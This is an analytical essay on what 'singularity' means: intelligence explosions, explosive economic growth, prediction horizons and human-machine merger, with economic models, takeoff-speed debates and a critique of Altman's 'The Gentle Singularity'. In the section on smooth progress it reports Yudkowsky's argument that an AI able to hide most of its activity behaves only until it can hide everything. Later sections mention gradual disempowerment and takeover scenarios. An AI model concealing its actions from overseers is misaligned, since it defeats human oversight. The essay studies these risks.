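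A quantity's growth rate can rise forever while the quantity stays finite on every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a quantity A that grows at the rate A × log(A), which behaves this way, as does Kurzweil's 2001 formula. If the logarithm is squared, A reaches infinity in a finite time. Nobody could distinguish such curves using a few decades of noisy economic data, so no one can establish from the data alone that an economy is heading for a singularity in the mathematical sense.

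The economist William Nordhaus looked for milder signs of acceleration in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that if computers were about to replace labor throughout the economy, statistics should already show signs such as accelerating productivity growth and a rising share of income going to owners of capital. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

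Nordhaus's tests are better at detecting an explosion that is close than one that is decades away. On a curve with Roodman's exponent, an economy grows by about 3.6 percent a year fifty years before it reaches infinity, and by 4.5 percent ten years later. Ordinary booms and recessions could easily hide that difference. His data also come from before AI systems did much research, so they show mainly that computers had not created a self-reinforcing cycle of growth by then.

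### Sunlight, bottlenecks and bad data

No economy can become infinite, because it has only a finite amount of matter and energy to use. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes a thinker closely associated with the technological singularity who found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". The sunlight that reaches Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much power as people now use. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would need all of that sunlight in about 35 years if its energy use grew at the same rate.

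People who expect explosive growth can accept this. Energy use doesn't have to rise as fast as output, and even if it did, the economy could grow to 9,000 times its present size before it ran out of sunlight.

Money could impose a tighter limit. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) shows that if AI companies can borrow only up to a fixed multiple of the capital they already own, and have to pay interest on the loans, their capital can grow at most exponentially. It therefore cannot become infinite by a fixed date, however good the technology is. It could still grow very fast, since growth of 50 percent every year is exponential.

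Economists are more troubled by the objection that some tasks may be impossible to speed up. A drug trial has to wait for the disease to progress, and some customers will insist on dealing with a person. If such tasks are essential, they hold back everything else. Suppose making a product takes ten hours of work, and machines learn to do nine of them instantly. If the tenth can't be shortened, workers can make ten times as much per hour but no more, however good the machines become. Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasize this kind of bottleneck. It could prevent the infinity in their own equations, in which machines can make up for any shortage of labor.

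A tenfold increase is still enormous, equal to nearly nine years of growth at 30 percent. If machines did 99 percent of the work, the limit would be a hundredfold increase, or about 17 and a half years of growth at that rate. As with a shortage of chips, the limit rules out a boom only if it is low, meaning that tasks machines can't do make up a large share of the economy and will continue to.

Explosive-growth models are weakest in their historical data. Nobody measured the world's population or output in 5000 BCE, and estimates for early periods rely heavily on guesswork. The choice of data and formula can also change the conclusion. Von Foerster thought Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. Yakovenko, who uses different estimates, finds that growth before 1700 followed a much slower curve, which would have reached infinity only in 3130. He dates the shift to a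 faster curve to around 1693 and attributes it to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If Yakovenko is right, no single law held for all of history and pointed to our century.

The date is uncertain even when the data are good. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the singularity year for population data up to 2000, and got a decent fit with all three by adjusting the exponent slightly.

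Even if the hyperbola is the wrong curve, growth isn't necessarily steady. In 2000 Robin Hanson fitted similar historical data with a sum of ordinary exponentials, one for each great economic transition, such as the spread of farming and of industry. According to Roodman, Hanson's pattern suggested that the economy's next mode of growth would have a doubling time measured in days. The historical record is compatible with either one smooth acceleration or a few sudden shifts, and in both cases growth has sped up dramatically before.

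### Thirty percent a year

Economists who discuss explosive growth usually mean something like 30 percent a year for a while, compared with 3 percent or less in standard forecasts, and rarely mean infinite output. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that Roodman's model gives a 50 percent chance of growth at that rate by 2043, four years before the model's median date for infinite output. Roodman likewise takes his result to suggest that output might increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, but will not become infinite. He adds that the same instability could end in a collapse if a larger economy destroyed resources it depends on.

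At 30 percent a year, the economy would double about every two years and eight months. After ten years it would be almost 14 times as large. Growing that much would take about 89 years at 3 percent. The boom could then end, for any of the reasons above, without the economy ever approaching infinite size.

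## Does one kind of singularity bring about the others?

People who expect one kind of singularity often expect the others to come with it. Sandberg noticed this when he compiled his list of nine meanings. He wrote that some of the meanings may imply one another, but that writers often conflate things that will probably happen together with things that must.

None of the four claims implies any of the others. One claim implies another only if the second must be true whenever the first is, so a single coherent story in which the first is true and the second false refutes the implication, even if the story is unlikely. The table gives a counterexample for each of the twelve pairs, counting each direction separately, along with a premise that would help the first claim imply the second. The "Link" column gives a rough judgment of how much the first event would raise the chance of the second.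 Since nothing becomes infinite, "hyperbolic growth" here means growth that follows a hyperbolic curve for a while.

| If this happens | would this follow? | Link | Extra premise | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Prediction horizon | strong | people don't know what the machines want, or which will prevail | people know the machines' aims and can forecast the results |
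| Intelligence explosion | Hyperbolic growth | moderate | machines also speed up physical work and experiments | superhuman software, but factories and drug trials as slow as before |
| Intelligence explosion | Merger | weak | people can connect their brains to machines, and want to | machines improve and people stay as they are |
| Prediction horizon | Intelligence explosion | weak | the new minds improve themselves ever faster | machines overtake people at a slow, steady pace |
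| Prediction horizon | Hyperbolic growth | weak | the new minds can expand production, and want to | superhuman minds that don't care about output |
| Prediction horizon | Merger | weak | the new minds are enhanced people | the new minds are separate machines |
| Merger | Intelligence explosion | moderate | each enhancement makes the next one faster to develop | one useful implant that nobody can improve much |
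| Merger | Prediction horizon | depends who is predicting | some people remain unenhanced | everyone is enhanced and keeps up |
| Merger | Hyperbolic growth | weak | enhanced people speed up physical work too | people use their implants mainly for entertainment |
| Hyperbolic growth | Intelligence explosion | moderate | the extra output pays for ever more intelligent machines | a vast number of robots of human ability |
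| Hyperbolic growth | Prediction horizon | weak | growth brings unfamiliar minds or ways of life | ever more of the same goods |
| Hyperbolic growth | Merger | weak | brain science and surgery advance as fast as output | robots do the work and nobody gets an implant |

### An intelligence explosion with ordinary economic growth

AI research could speed up enormously inside data centers while the world outside changed little. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes a "software" explosion, in which better software keeps AI progress accelerating without AI-driven improvements in chip design or production. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first. The software feedback loop is also the fastest of the three, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

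Whether the economy would follow depends on the work AI still couldn't do, which can be a bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such bottlenecks "weak links". Suppose software makes up 2 percent of an economy's costs and then becomes free and unlimited. If software can't replace anything else, people can only shift the 2 percent they used to spend on it to other work, so output rises by about 2 percent.

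Research is also slowed by the tasks that machines haven't taken over. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit overall output.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated future economic growth. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060. Neither simulation assumes an intelligence explosion, so they aren't direct evidence of what one would do. But they show that growth can stay modest for decades while machines take over more of the work.

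Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, come closer to testing the link. They consider an economy in which machines do the research but people are still needed to produce goods. Under one standard estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, automating research raises long-run growth in output per person from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, that means a rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

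A burst of faster growth could come first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. These AI researchers might also work out how to automate production, which would supply the missing premise. Estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find also vary a lot between industries. If all research were as productive as research on computer chips has been, automating it could be enough to make growth explosive.

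Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one field helps researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it, provided that automation spreads fast enough.

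The link between an intelligence explosion and an economic one depends heavily on how fast machines take over the tasks people still do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that researchers have no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back progress. The link is not weak, because an AI system far better than any human engineer would probably be good at designing robots, but someone would still have to build and test them.

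### A runaway that never reaches infinity

Even within AI research, runaway improvement need not follow a hyperbola. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps because each new system takes time to develop. If every step takes at least a week, no more than 52 fit into a year. Each step adds a finite amount, so AI's ability is finite on every date, however large the steps become.

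Growth would reach infinity only if the steps kept getting shorter, fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely, so he regards growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity as the default form of an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers draws a related distinction between an intelligence explosion and a "speed explosion", and says either could happen without the other. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, describes a speed explosion. If each two-year step instead made machines 10 percent more intelligent but no faster, the steps would stay the same length, and the machines' intelligence would double about every fifteen years. Chalmers's core sense of "singularity" requires only an intelligence explosion.

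### Explosive growth without superintelligence

Machines no more intelligent than people could also make an economy grow explosively. At present, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to work with them. Trammell and Korinek explain that if robots could do those people's jobs, growth would depend mainly on how quickly robots could build more robots. If each robot built one more every year and none wore out, there would be 1,024 times as many after ten years.

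That growth is exponential. If the robots' design improved at a steady rate, growth would accelerate but not reach infinity on any date. If robots also did the research, growth would be hyperbolic in most versions of Trammell and Korinek's model. None of this growth requires robots to have ideas that people couldn't have had.

The long hyperbolic growth of the human population is a precedent for accelerating growth without greater intelligence, since economists attribute it to more inventors, not more intelligent ones. In Sandberg (2011), *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, extremely rapid growth likewise depends on minds, human or artificial, becoming cheap to copy. Sandberg's earlier survey describes a model by Robin Hanson in which machines that can replace people make the economy double in months. The model doesn't assume that technology improves faster as the economy speeds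 up.

But this counterexample might not last long, because a billion robot researchers of human ability would have a good chance of working out how to build more intelligent ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that better AI will speed up robotics and that the resulting industrial growth will speed up AI. It measures that growth in physical goods and buildings, partly because GDP could be a poor guide to it. Explosive growth would therefore be some reason to expect an intelligence explosion, but only if the extra research more than offset diminishing returns.

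Some curves that reach infinity are even weaker evidence about intelligence. Suppose an AI system improves from one mistake in 100 tasks to one in 1,000, and then stops making mistakes. The average number of tasks between mistakes rises from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while accuracy rises only from 99 to 99.9 to 100 percent. Ord points out that METR's measure of the longest tasks AI can complete behaves somewhat like this. If that measure became infinite, AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests, but might still lack other abilities that people have.

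### Reaching the prediction horizon slowly

Vinge's argument requires minds that people can't follow, but those minds don't have to arrive quickly. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. For example, if nearly everyone scores between 100 and 110 on some scale and machines gain one point a year, machines take ten years to pass through the human range, and a century later they are 100 points above it. Progress never accelerates, and no machine has to help design its successor.

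Even so, the change could look sudden. People are better at noticing differences in intelligence near their own level than far below it, so they might see little progress for decades and then a rapid rise. That impression isn't evidence of a runaway, because it could arise even if the rate of progress stayed the same.

Slow progress would probably make the loss of predictability more gradual, as Vinge hoped a soft takeoff would. But if the machines kept improving, they might eventually become too advanced for any model a person could use.

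Prediction can also fail without a superhuman mind. Sandberg's survey includes a simple market model by Hamacher, in which supply and demand repeatedly adjust to each other. Under some settings, the market becomes chaotic, so small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. If the error doubled every month, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a forecast by only about ten months. The point beyond which forecasts fail moves forward as time passes, as it does with other ordinary limits on foresight.

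### Why the link from explosion to horizon is the strongest

Of these claims, the intelligence explosion and Vinge's are the most closely connected. An intelligence explosion would produce minds far beyond people's, which is the main condition for Vinge's argument. It would probably also produce them quickly, leaving people little time to replace models that had stopped working.

Superintelligent machines may not make the future unpredictable if people know the machines' goals, as a chess beginner knows that the champion is trying to win. Good's condition that the machine be docile would therefore make the future more predictable, if anyone could meet it.

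An intelligence explosion might also stop early. Ord lists several possible ceilings well below the limits of intelligence, including the best that neural networks can do and gaps in the training data. An explosion that ended with machines slightly better than the best human scientists would transform research, but people could probably still follow the machines' reasoning. Whether an explosion leads to a horizon therefore depends on how far it goes and what the resulting minds try to do.

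### Keeping up is not the same as predicting

Moravec expected people who merge with machines to keep up with events, so a merger might create a prediction horizon only for people who stay unenhanced. But enhancement might not make forecasting easier. A forecaster who becomes a thousand times as intelligent has to predict the behavior of people who are just as enhanced. Forecasters today are roughly as intelligent as the politicians and investors they study, yet they often fail to predict elections and stock prices. Enhanced people might understand each development as it happened and still be unable to predict far ahead.

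A merger could also start an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought that people with brain implants would be likely to use their extra intelligence to design the next generation of implants. The speed of this process would again depend on how long each step took. If every new implant needed ten years of development and medical trials, only ten generations would fit into a century. With a 10 percent gain each time, people would be about 2.6 times as intelligent at the end of the century as at the start, which would be an extraordinary change but hardly a runaway one.

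### Mild versions agree and bold versions conflict

In 2007, Yudkowsky observed that the main schools of thought about the singularity support each other in their mild forms but tend to contradict each other in their bold ones. It is easy to believe all at once that technology is speeding up, that minds more intelligent than ours would make the future very strange, and that such minds could improve themselves. But using today's trend in computing to make precise predictions about 2099 conflicts with the bold claim that nobody can predict what happens after superhuman minds arrive. It also conflicts with the bold version of the intelligence explosion, because machines that think much faster than people would break the trend.

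Evidence for one claim can therefore count against another. If Kurzweil's forecasts kept coming true to the year, we would have more reason to trust smooth trends and less reason to believe in a nearby prediction horizon. Some meanings on Sandberg's list conflict more directly. For the physicist Theodore Modis, the singularity is the moment when growth stops accelerating and starts to slow down. Sandberg cites an analysis by D. J. LePoire that puts this moment at around 1925 for physics. A slowdown in AI would fit Modis's meaning but would be evidence against a singularity in Good's sense.

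Evidence for one of the four claims thus supports another only to the extent that there is also evidence for the premise connecting them. For example, if AI systems began designing better AI systems at an accelerating rate, this would support expecting an economic explosion only to the extent that we also had reason to think machines could speed up physical work and experiments.

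## Can a singularity be gentle?

None of the four claims implies another, but someone can make all of them at once. Altman comes close in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of about 2,000 words that he published in June 2025. He also claims that people will live through the change without noticing a sudden break.

### Several meanings in one essay

| Words in the essay | Sense of "singularity" | What would have to be true |
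|---|---|---|
| "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | a boundary | people can't turn back, or can't see ahead |
| "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" | intelligence explosion | AI speeds up the research that improves AI |
| "the merge happens slowly" | merger forecast | people connect their minds to machines |
| "robots that can build other robots" | explosive growth | machines multiply with little human labor |
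| "wonders become routine, and then table stakes" | weak sense | people get used to new technology |

An event horizon could stand for a point of no return or a limit to foresight. Altman must mean a point of no return, because he goes on to forecast the next few years. He expects systems that reach novel insights in 2026, and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. Near the end he writes that "most of the path in front of us is now lit". He does find it hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but forecasting ten years ahead has always been hard.

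The blogger prinz (2026), in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, reads Altman more narrowly, as meaning that AI agents that write software had put OpenAI on a path to automating AI research. OpenAI had released one such agent, Codex, less than four weeks before Altman's essay. It later set itself the goals of an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. On this reading, the sentence would be a version of Good's claim with dates attached. But the evidence is circumstantial, since Altman mentions coding agents in the essay without linking them to the horizon.

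Altman is careful to concede that people using AI tools to build better AI is not the same as an AI rewriting its own code. He is less careful when he calls this process "larval" recursive self-improvement, because the word suggests that today's weak loop will grow into a strong one, which Good's critics dispute.

The passage on robots is the least gentle part of the essay. Altman imagines people building the first million humanoid robots by conventional means. Those robots then mine ore, drive trucks and run the factories that make more robots, much as in the robot economy that Trammell and Korinek describe.

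"Wonders become routine" is true of electric light and air travel, so it doesn't help to identify a singularity. In 1993, Vinge also expected the idea of a singularity to become commonplace as the event approached, but he wrote that the event itself "may still be a great surprise and a greater unknown".

### Smooth progress can be fast

The essay's central argument is that technological progress is "one smooth curve", so living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable". That conclusion follows only if smooth change gives people enough time to respond.

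Suppose some measure of AI's ability doubles every year. Then, over two years, the pace picks up steadily until the measure doubles every month.

| Period | Growth over the year | Growth on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the change | 2-fold | 0.2 percent |
| First year of the change | 13-fold | 1.2 percent |
| Second year of the change | about 600-fold | 2.3 percent |
| Year after the change | 4,096-fold | 2.3 percent |

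The measure never rises by more than about 2.3 percent in a day, so nobody could identify a day when it jumped. But over the two years of the change it grows more than 8,000-fold, and that much growth would have taken 13 years at the old pace. If a parliament took a year to pass a law, the systems it had debated could be hundreds of times weaker than the ones in use by then.

Altman himself raises the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. If progress normally meant one doubling a year, a decade's worth in a month would mean a doubling every three days, though the curve could still be smooth.

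In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest. Each point on it is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimeter away, but nobody would want to ski down it. He was discussing Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. AI that is significantly better than people follows within another year.

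Smooth progress in a technology can also have abrupt effects. Yudkowsky made this point in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), arguing with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects powerful AI to arrive gradually. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its builders had a reactor that almost could. Likewise, an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has a reason to behave, but it may lose that reason once it can hide everything. Its ability to hide could improve gradually while its behavior changed overnight.

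Christiano argues that AI's effects will be gradual because developers try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise steadily and weaker systems should change the world before stronger ones do. On this view, humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees without such intermediate steps because evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful. Yudkowsky replied that a small change in brain design still gave humans a vast range of new abilities, and that AI developers might stumble on something similar. Christiano at least gives a reason why smooth progress should have smooth effects, whereas Altman's essay relies on the shape of the progress curve.

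### The same view from every year

Altman is right that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". But an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, so this appearance can't show that anyone has crossed a boundary.

The journalist Kevin Kelly had already used this fact to argue against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same kind of graph and concluded that the singularity was about to happen. Kelly decided that the singularity was a mirage that moves with the observer.

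In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed but argued that later doublings matter more, much as in his parable of the lily pads. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, also in three doublings, and changed how people lived.

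This is a good reply to Kelly, but it weakens Altman's argument. Altman asks readers to compare how alarming a forecast of near-AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years actually felt. If two stretches of one curve can differ as much as Kurzweil's two did, an uneventful 2020 to 2025 is weak evidence that 2030 to 2035 will be uneventful too.

### A point of no return that feels ordinary

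A better defense of the essay's opening comes from physics. A traveler should notice nothing as she crosses the horizon of a very large black hole, so the fact that life felt normal in 2025 would not count against Altman's claim.

History may contain similar cases. In the discussion under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant picks 1700 as the first time when growth in world output would have looked explosive, and argues that the point of no return had already passed by then. In a present-day equivalent, American output might double in 15 years and then again in 7. A cautious observer would wait until the end of the second doubling to say that growth had entered a faster mode.

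This reading makes the essay more plausible but no more reassuring. The traveler's calm doesn't last. Inside a black hole with the mass of a billion Suns, she has at most about four hours before she reaches the center, and gravity tears her apart on the way. At a small black hole, gravity tears her apart before she reaches the horizon. Physicists also disagree about whether crossing the horizon is calm at all. Almheiri, Marolf and colleagues (2012), in *Black Holes: Complementarity or Firewalls?*, argued that a calm crossing conflicts with two other widely held beliefs about black holes, and that the most conservative solution may be that the traveler burns up at the horizon.

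Altman writes that "from a relativistic perspective" the singularity happens bit by bit. In relativity, however, a fall into a black hole is soon over for the traveler and looks slow only to people watching from far away.

If a singularity is like an event horizon, it is also hard to know that anyone has crossed it. An event horizon separates what will eventually escape from what never will, so its position depends on the future. Visser (2014), in *Physical observability of horizons*, imagines a laboratory surrounded by a distant, collapsing shell of dust. If the shell is heavy enough, a horizon can already enclose the laboratory while space inside the shell is still flat and the laboratory's instruments detect nothing. Whether that horizon exists depends on what the dust does later.

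Anyone who says that humanity has passed the event horizon is therefore predicting that no war, ban or technical obstacle will stop what is coming. Altman may be right, but evidence for this prediction would have to be about those obstacles.

Visser recommends that physicists instead work with the apparent horizon, a boundary that instruments in a laboratory of finite size can detect. The closest thing in AI might be the point at which AI research begins to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it had not reached that point by September 2026.

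An unnoticed point of no return could be even worse than a sudden one, because nobody would try to turn back. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any single leap in AI. Companies would replace workers and then managers with AI, and governments would depend less on their citizens. Each step might look reasonable, but institutions that no longer needed people could slowly stop serving them.

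Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such stories underestimate how much people would resist. People act on what they expect. For example, customers who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by people anticipating advanced AI. It could happen while the technology improved smoothly, or before the feared machines existed.

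Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will react too little, while Jedlička expects them to react strongly. Both accounts start from gradual technical progress, but neither describes a gentle outcome.

### Soft takeoffs and who can keep up

Vinge and Kurzweil discussed a gradual singularity long before Altman. In the online *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), an audience member asked whether people would notice the singularity or wake up on the other side of it. Kurzweil expected life to become "progressively more exciting". Vinge said he knew people who half-seriously suggested that it had already happened.

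Kurzweil and Vinge both put a condition on a smooth transition. Kurzweil said people would be able to keep up, but only by merging with the technology. Vinge repeated Moravec's point about riding the curve and added that the transition "could be pretty unknowable" for someone with only human intellect.

Altman also predicts a smooth transition, but without the condition. He expects only some people to "plug in" and many to go on living much as before, yet he promises everyone a manageable experience. He argues that "people are capable of adapting to almost anything". Vinge and Kurzweil would have asked how unchanged people could adapt to minds they can't understand.

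Vinge also continued to take a hard takeoff seriously. In a 2008 essay, excerpted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's latest ideas about the singularity*, he described a research group that finally gets one experiment right and transforms the world within hours.

### How fast is a slow takeoff?

Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. In 2018 Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, a definition that statisticians could check against economic data.

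Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly five times the average between 2000 and 2019. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, gives an example in which AI can do any work people do and its output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output stays constant.

| Year | AI output at end of year, as a share of human output | Growth of total output during the year |
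|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 percent | 2 percent |
| 2 | 11 percent | 7 percent |
| 3 | 33 percent | 20 percent |
| 4 | 100 percent | 50 percent |
| 5 | 300 percent | 100 percent |
| 6 | 900 percent | 150 percent |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and even slow growth in human output would complete the doubling. Total output then doubles again in the fifth year. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, though growth goes from ordinary to unprecedented in about three years.

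The definition allows so much because it compares each doubling only with earlier ones. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies the same test to estimates of past world output. The economy has almost always doubled over some period before it first doubled in a quarter of that time. The only exceptions are a doubling between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and probably one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution therefore also counts as slow by this standard.

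Christiano did not expect a slow takeoff to feel gentle either. He thought the most powerful AI would arrive in a world "where crazy stuff is already happening" and people were probably already alarmed. A slow takeoff might also bring large effects sooner than a sudden breakthrough would, because weaker AI systems would transform the economy first. The LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* therefore recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, since readers will take "slow" to mean there is plenty of time.

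Yudkowsky objected that economic output is the wrong thing to watch. He thought regulation and reluctance could keep AI from affecting most of the economy, so that growth would look gentle, staying near 5 percent a year, until a superintelligence abruptly killed everyone.

Some people prefer a gradual takeoff because it would be safer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by two outside writers, makes that case and suggests that this is probably what Altman has in mind when he speaks of slow takeoff. It argues that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it, presumably because researchers can then study the powerful systems themselves. This is a sensible reason to aim for a gradual takeoff, but it doesn't make one likely. Altman himself ends with a wish: "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence."

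### The calm, and two explanations of it

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Altman's essay passage by passage in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He writes that if the takeoff has started, the present is "the calm before the storm", because the world would become strange when superintelligence is built, not when it is merely close. He is also unimpressed by Altman's assurance that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, since people did both in 1000 BCE.

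Mowshowitz objects that adaptation has limits, because people can't adapt to something that kills them or takes the resources they need to live. After the Industrial Revolution, workers found new jobs that machines couldn't do, but if AI does everything better than people, it will do the new jobs better too. He is equally doubtful about people merging with machines. For a while, a person and a computer playing chess together could beat a computer playing alone, but eventually the person had nothing to add.

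Mowshowitz's most important objection concerns control. Altman plans to solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz complains that Altman names the problem without explaining how to solve it. Whether a singularity stays gentle depends on that solution, because very able machines could be helpful or lethal, and a curve of their abilities looks the same in both cases.

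James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic growth, is more sympathetic. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please!, he treats Altman's essay partly as an attempt to persuade, but finds its thesis plausible because important technologies have usually taken a long time to move from the laboratory to the market and raise productivity. In June 2025 he saw heavy investment and bold talk from executives, but no sign in the broad economic data, or in how many businesses were using AI, that a transformation was imminent.

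This is a better argument for gentleness than Altman's own. People need time to reorganize their work, and that delay can soften the effects of even rapid progress. But the argument also undermines the essay's timetable, because slow adoption would delay the benefits along with the disruption.

Mowshowitz agrees that people have been slow to use AI. He thinks life still seems normal largely because most people haven't worked out what existing systems can do. Pethokoukis sees this delay as a reason to expect gradual change, while Mowshowitz infers from it that much of the change is still to come. Slow adoption will protect people as long as AI's effects depend on people choosing to use it, but it would protect them much less from AI that could start businesses and run factories by itself.

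### Giving up the jump

Still, there is a good case that a singularity need not be a sudden break. Good's argument never required one, and Kurzweil told Kelly that he didn't think of the singularity as a discrete event. Whether a change looks sudden also depends on how closely people examine it. Vinge (2010) suggested in *The Technological Singularity* that the best precedent might be the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. It looks abrupt in the history of life, but it took millions of years. He thought the coming era might produce as much variety in decades.

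People who drop the claim that the change must be sudden still have to say what makes it a singularity. Runaway growth in machine intelligence would qualify even if it were smooth, and so would a slow merger of people with machines. Getting used to better software would not, unless the spread of electricity and the telephone also counts as a singularity.

It may also be hard to recognize a gradual singularity while it is happening. Kelly thinks people inside such a transition can't perceive it. *The Singularity Is Always Near* illustrates this with a story about cavemen around a fire, in which one realizes that they are all talking and the others assume he is drunk. The story doesn't quite support Kelly, because the caveman is right and has noticed the change from the inside. He can also prove it to the others by pointing out that they are using words to argue with him.

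## What have AI executives meant when they say the singularity is here?

During 2026, the heads of three AI companies said that the singularity had begun or was about to. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said it five times. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said it once and explained what he meant in three interviews. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said it in July and again in December, and his two statements are hard to reconcile.

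| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Words | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | Musk | "We have entered the Singularity" | weak sense |
| January | Musk | "a point of no return" | a boundary, with AI overtaking people |
| January 31 | Musk | "the very early stages of the singularity" | growth, measured in energy |
| May | Hassabis | "the foothills of the singularity" | the years around AGI |
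| July | Altman | "in the singularity" | superintelligence coming within reach |
| July | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | weak sense |
| December | Altman | "on the eve of the singularity" | intelligence explosion and prediction horizon |

The last column is a judgment, based mostly on the evidence each man offered. Only Hassabis explained at any length what he meant by "singularity."

### Musk: from holiday coding to the power of the Sun

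Musk posted "We have entered the Singularity" on X in reply to a developer's account of coding over the holidays. If that account was his evidence, it showed that one experienced person could program much faster than before, which could happen without any runaway. It would support Good's claim only if the people who build AI systems had gained as much and each improved system helped them finish the next one sooner. One productive holiday can't show that trend, so the remark fits the weak sense best.

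Musk gave a fuller version on the podcast *Moonshots*, which the Italian news agency LaPresse summarized on January 7. He called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. As evidence, he said AI was already growing exponentially because algorithms, chips and data were all improving.

If each of those three doubled its contribution every year, together they would make AI eight times as powerful each year, by whatever measure Musk has in mind, and the doubling time would stay at four months. That is still exponential growth, in which no date marks a change in how the growth works. To show that people had passed a point of no return, Musk would have had to show that a war, a ban or a shortage of chips could no longer stop the process.

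He touched on two other meanings in the same interview. He said that mass production of Tesla's humanoid robot would start in April, with a target of millions a year, enough to matter for a growth explosion. He also said that his company Neuralink would make brain implants in high volume during 2026, which would matter for a merger. But the implant project he singled out would restore sight to blind people rather than multiply anyone's intelligence.

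At the end of January, Musk saw a sign of the singularity in Moltbook, a new social network where AI agents post messages to one another. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reports that on a Friday Musk answered "Yeah" to a post that read "We're in the singularity". The next day he called Moltbook "Just the very early stages of the singularity" and added that people were using "much less than a billionth of the power of our Sun".

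The agents' conversations were weak evidence for this. Ma notes that people may have written some of the most sensational posts, or prompted bots to write them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, to whom Musk was replying, saw a resemblance to the opening of many science-fiction stories about AI takeovers, but he was sure only of "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale".

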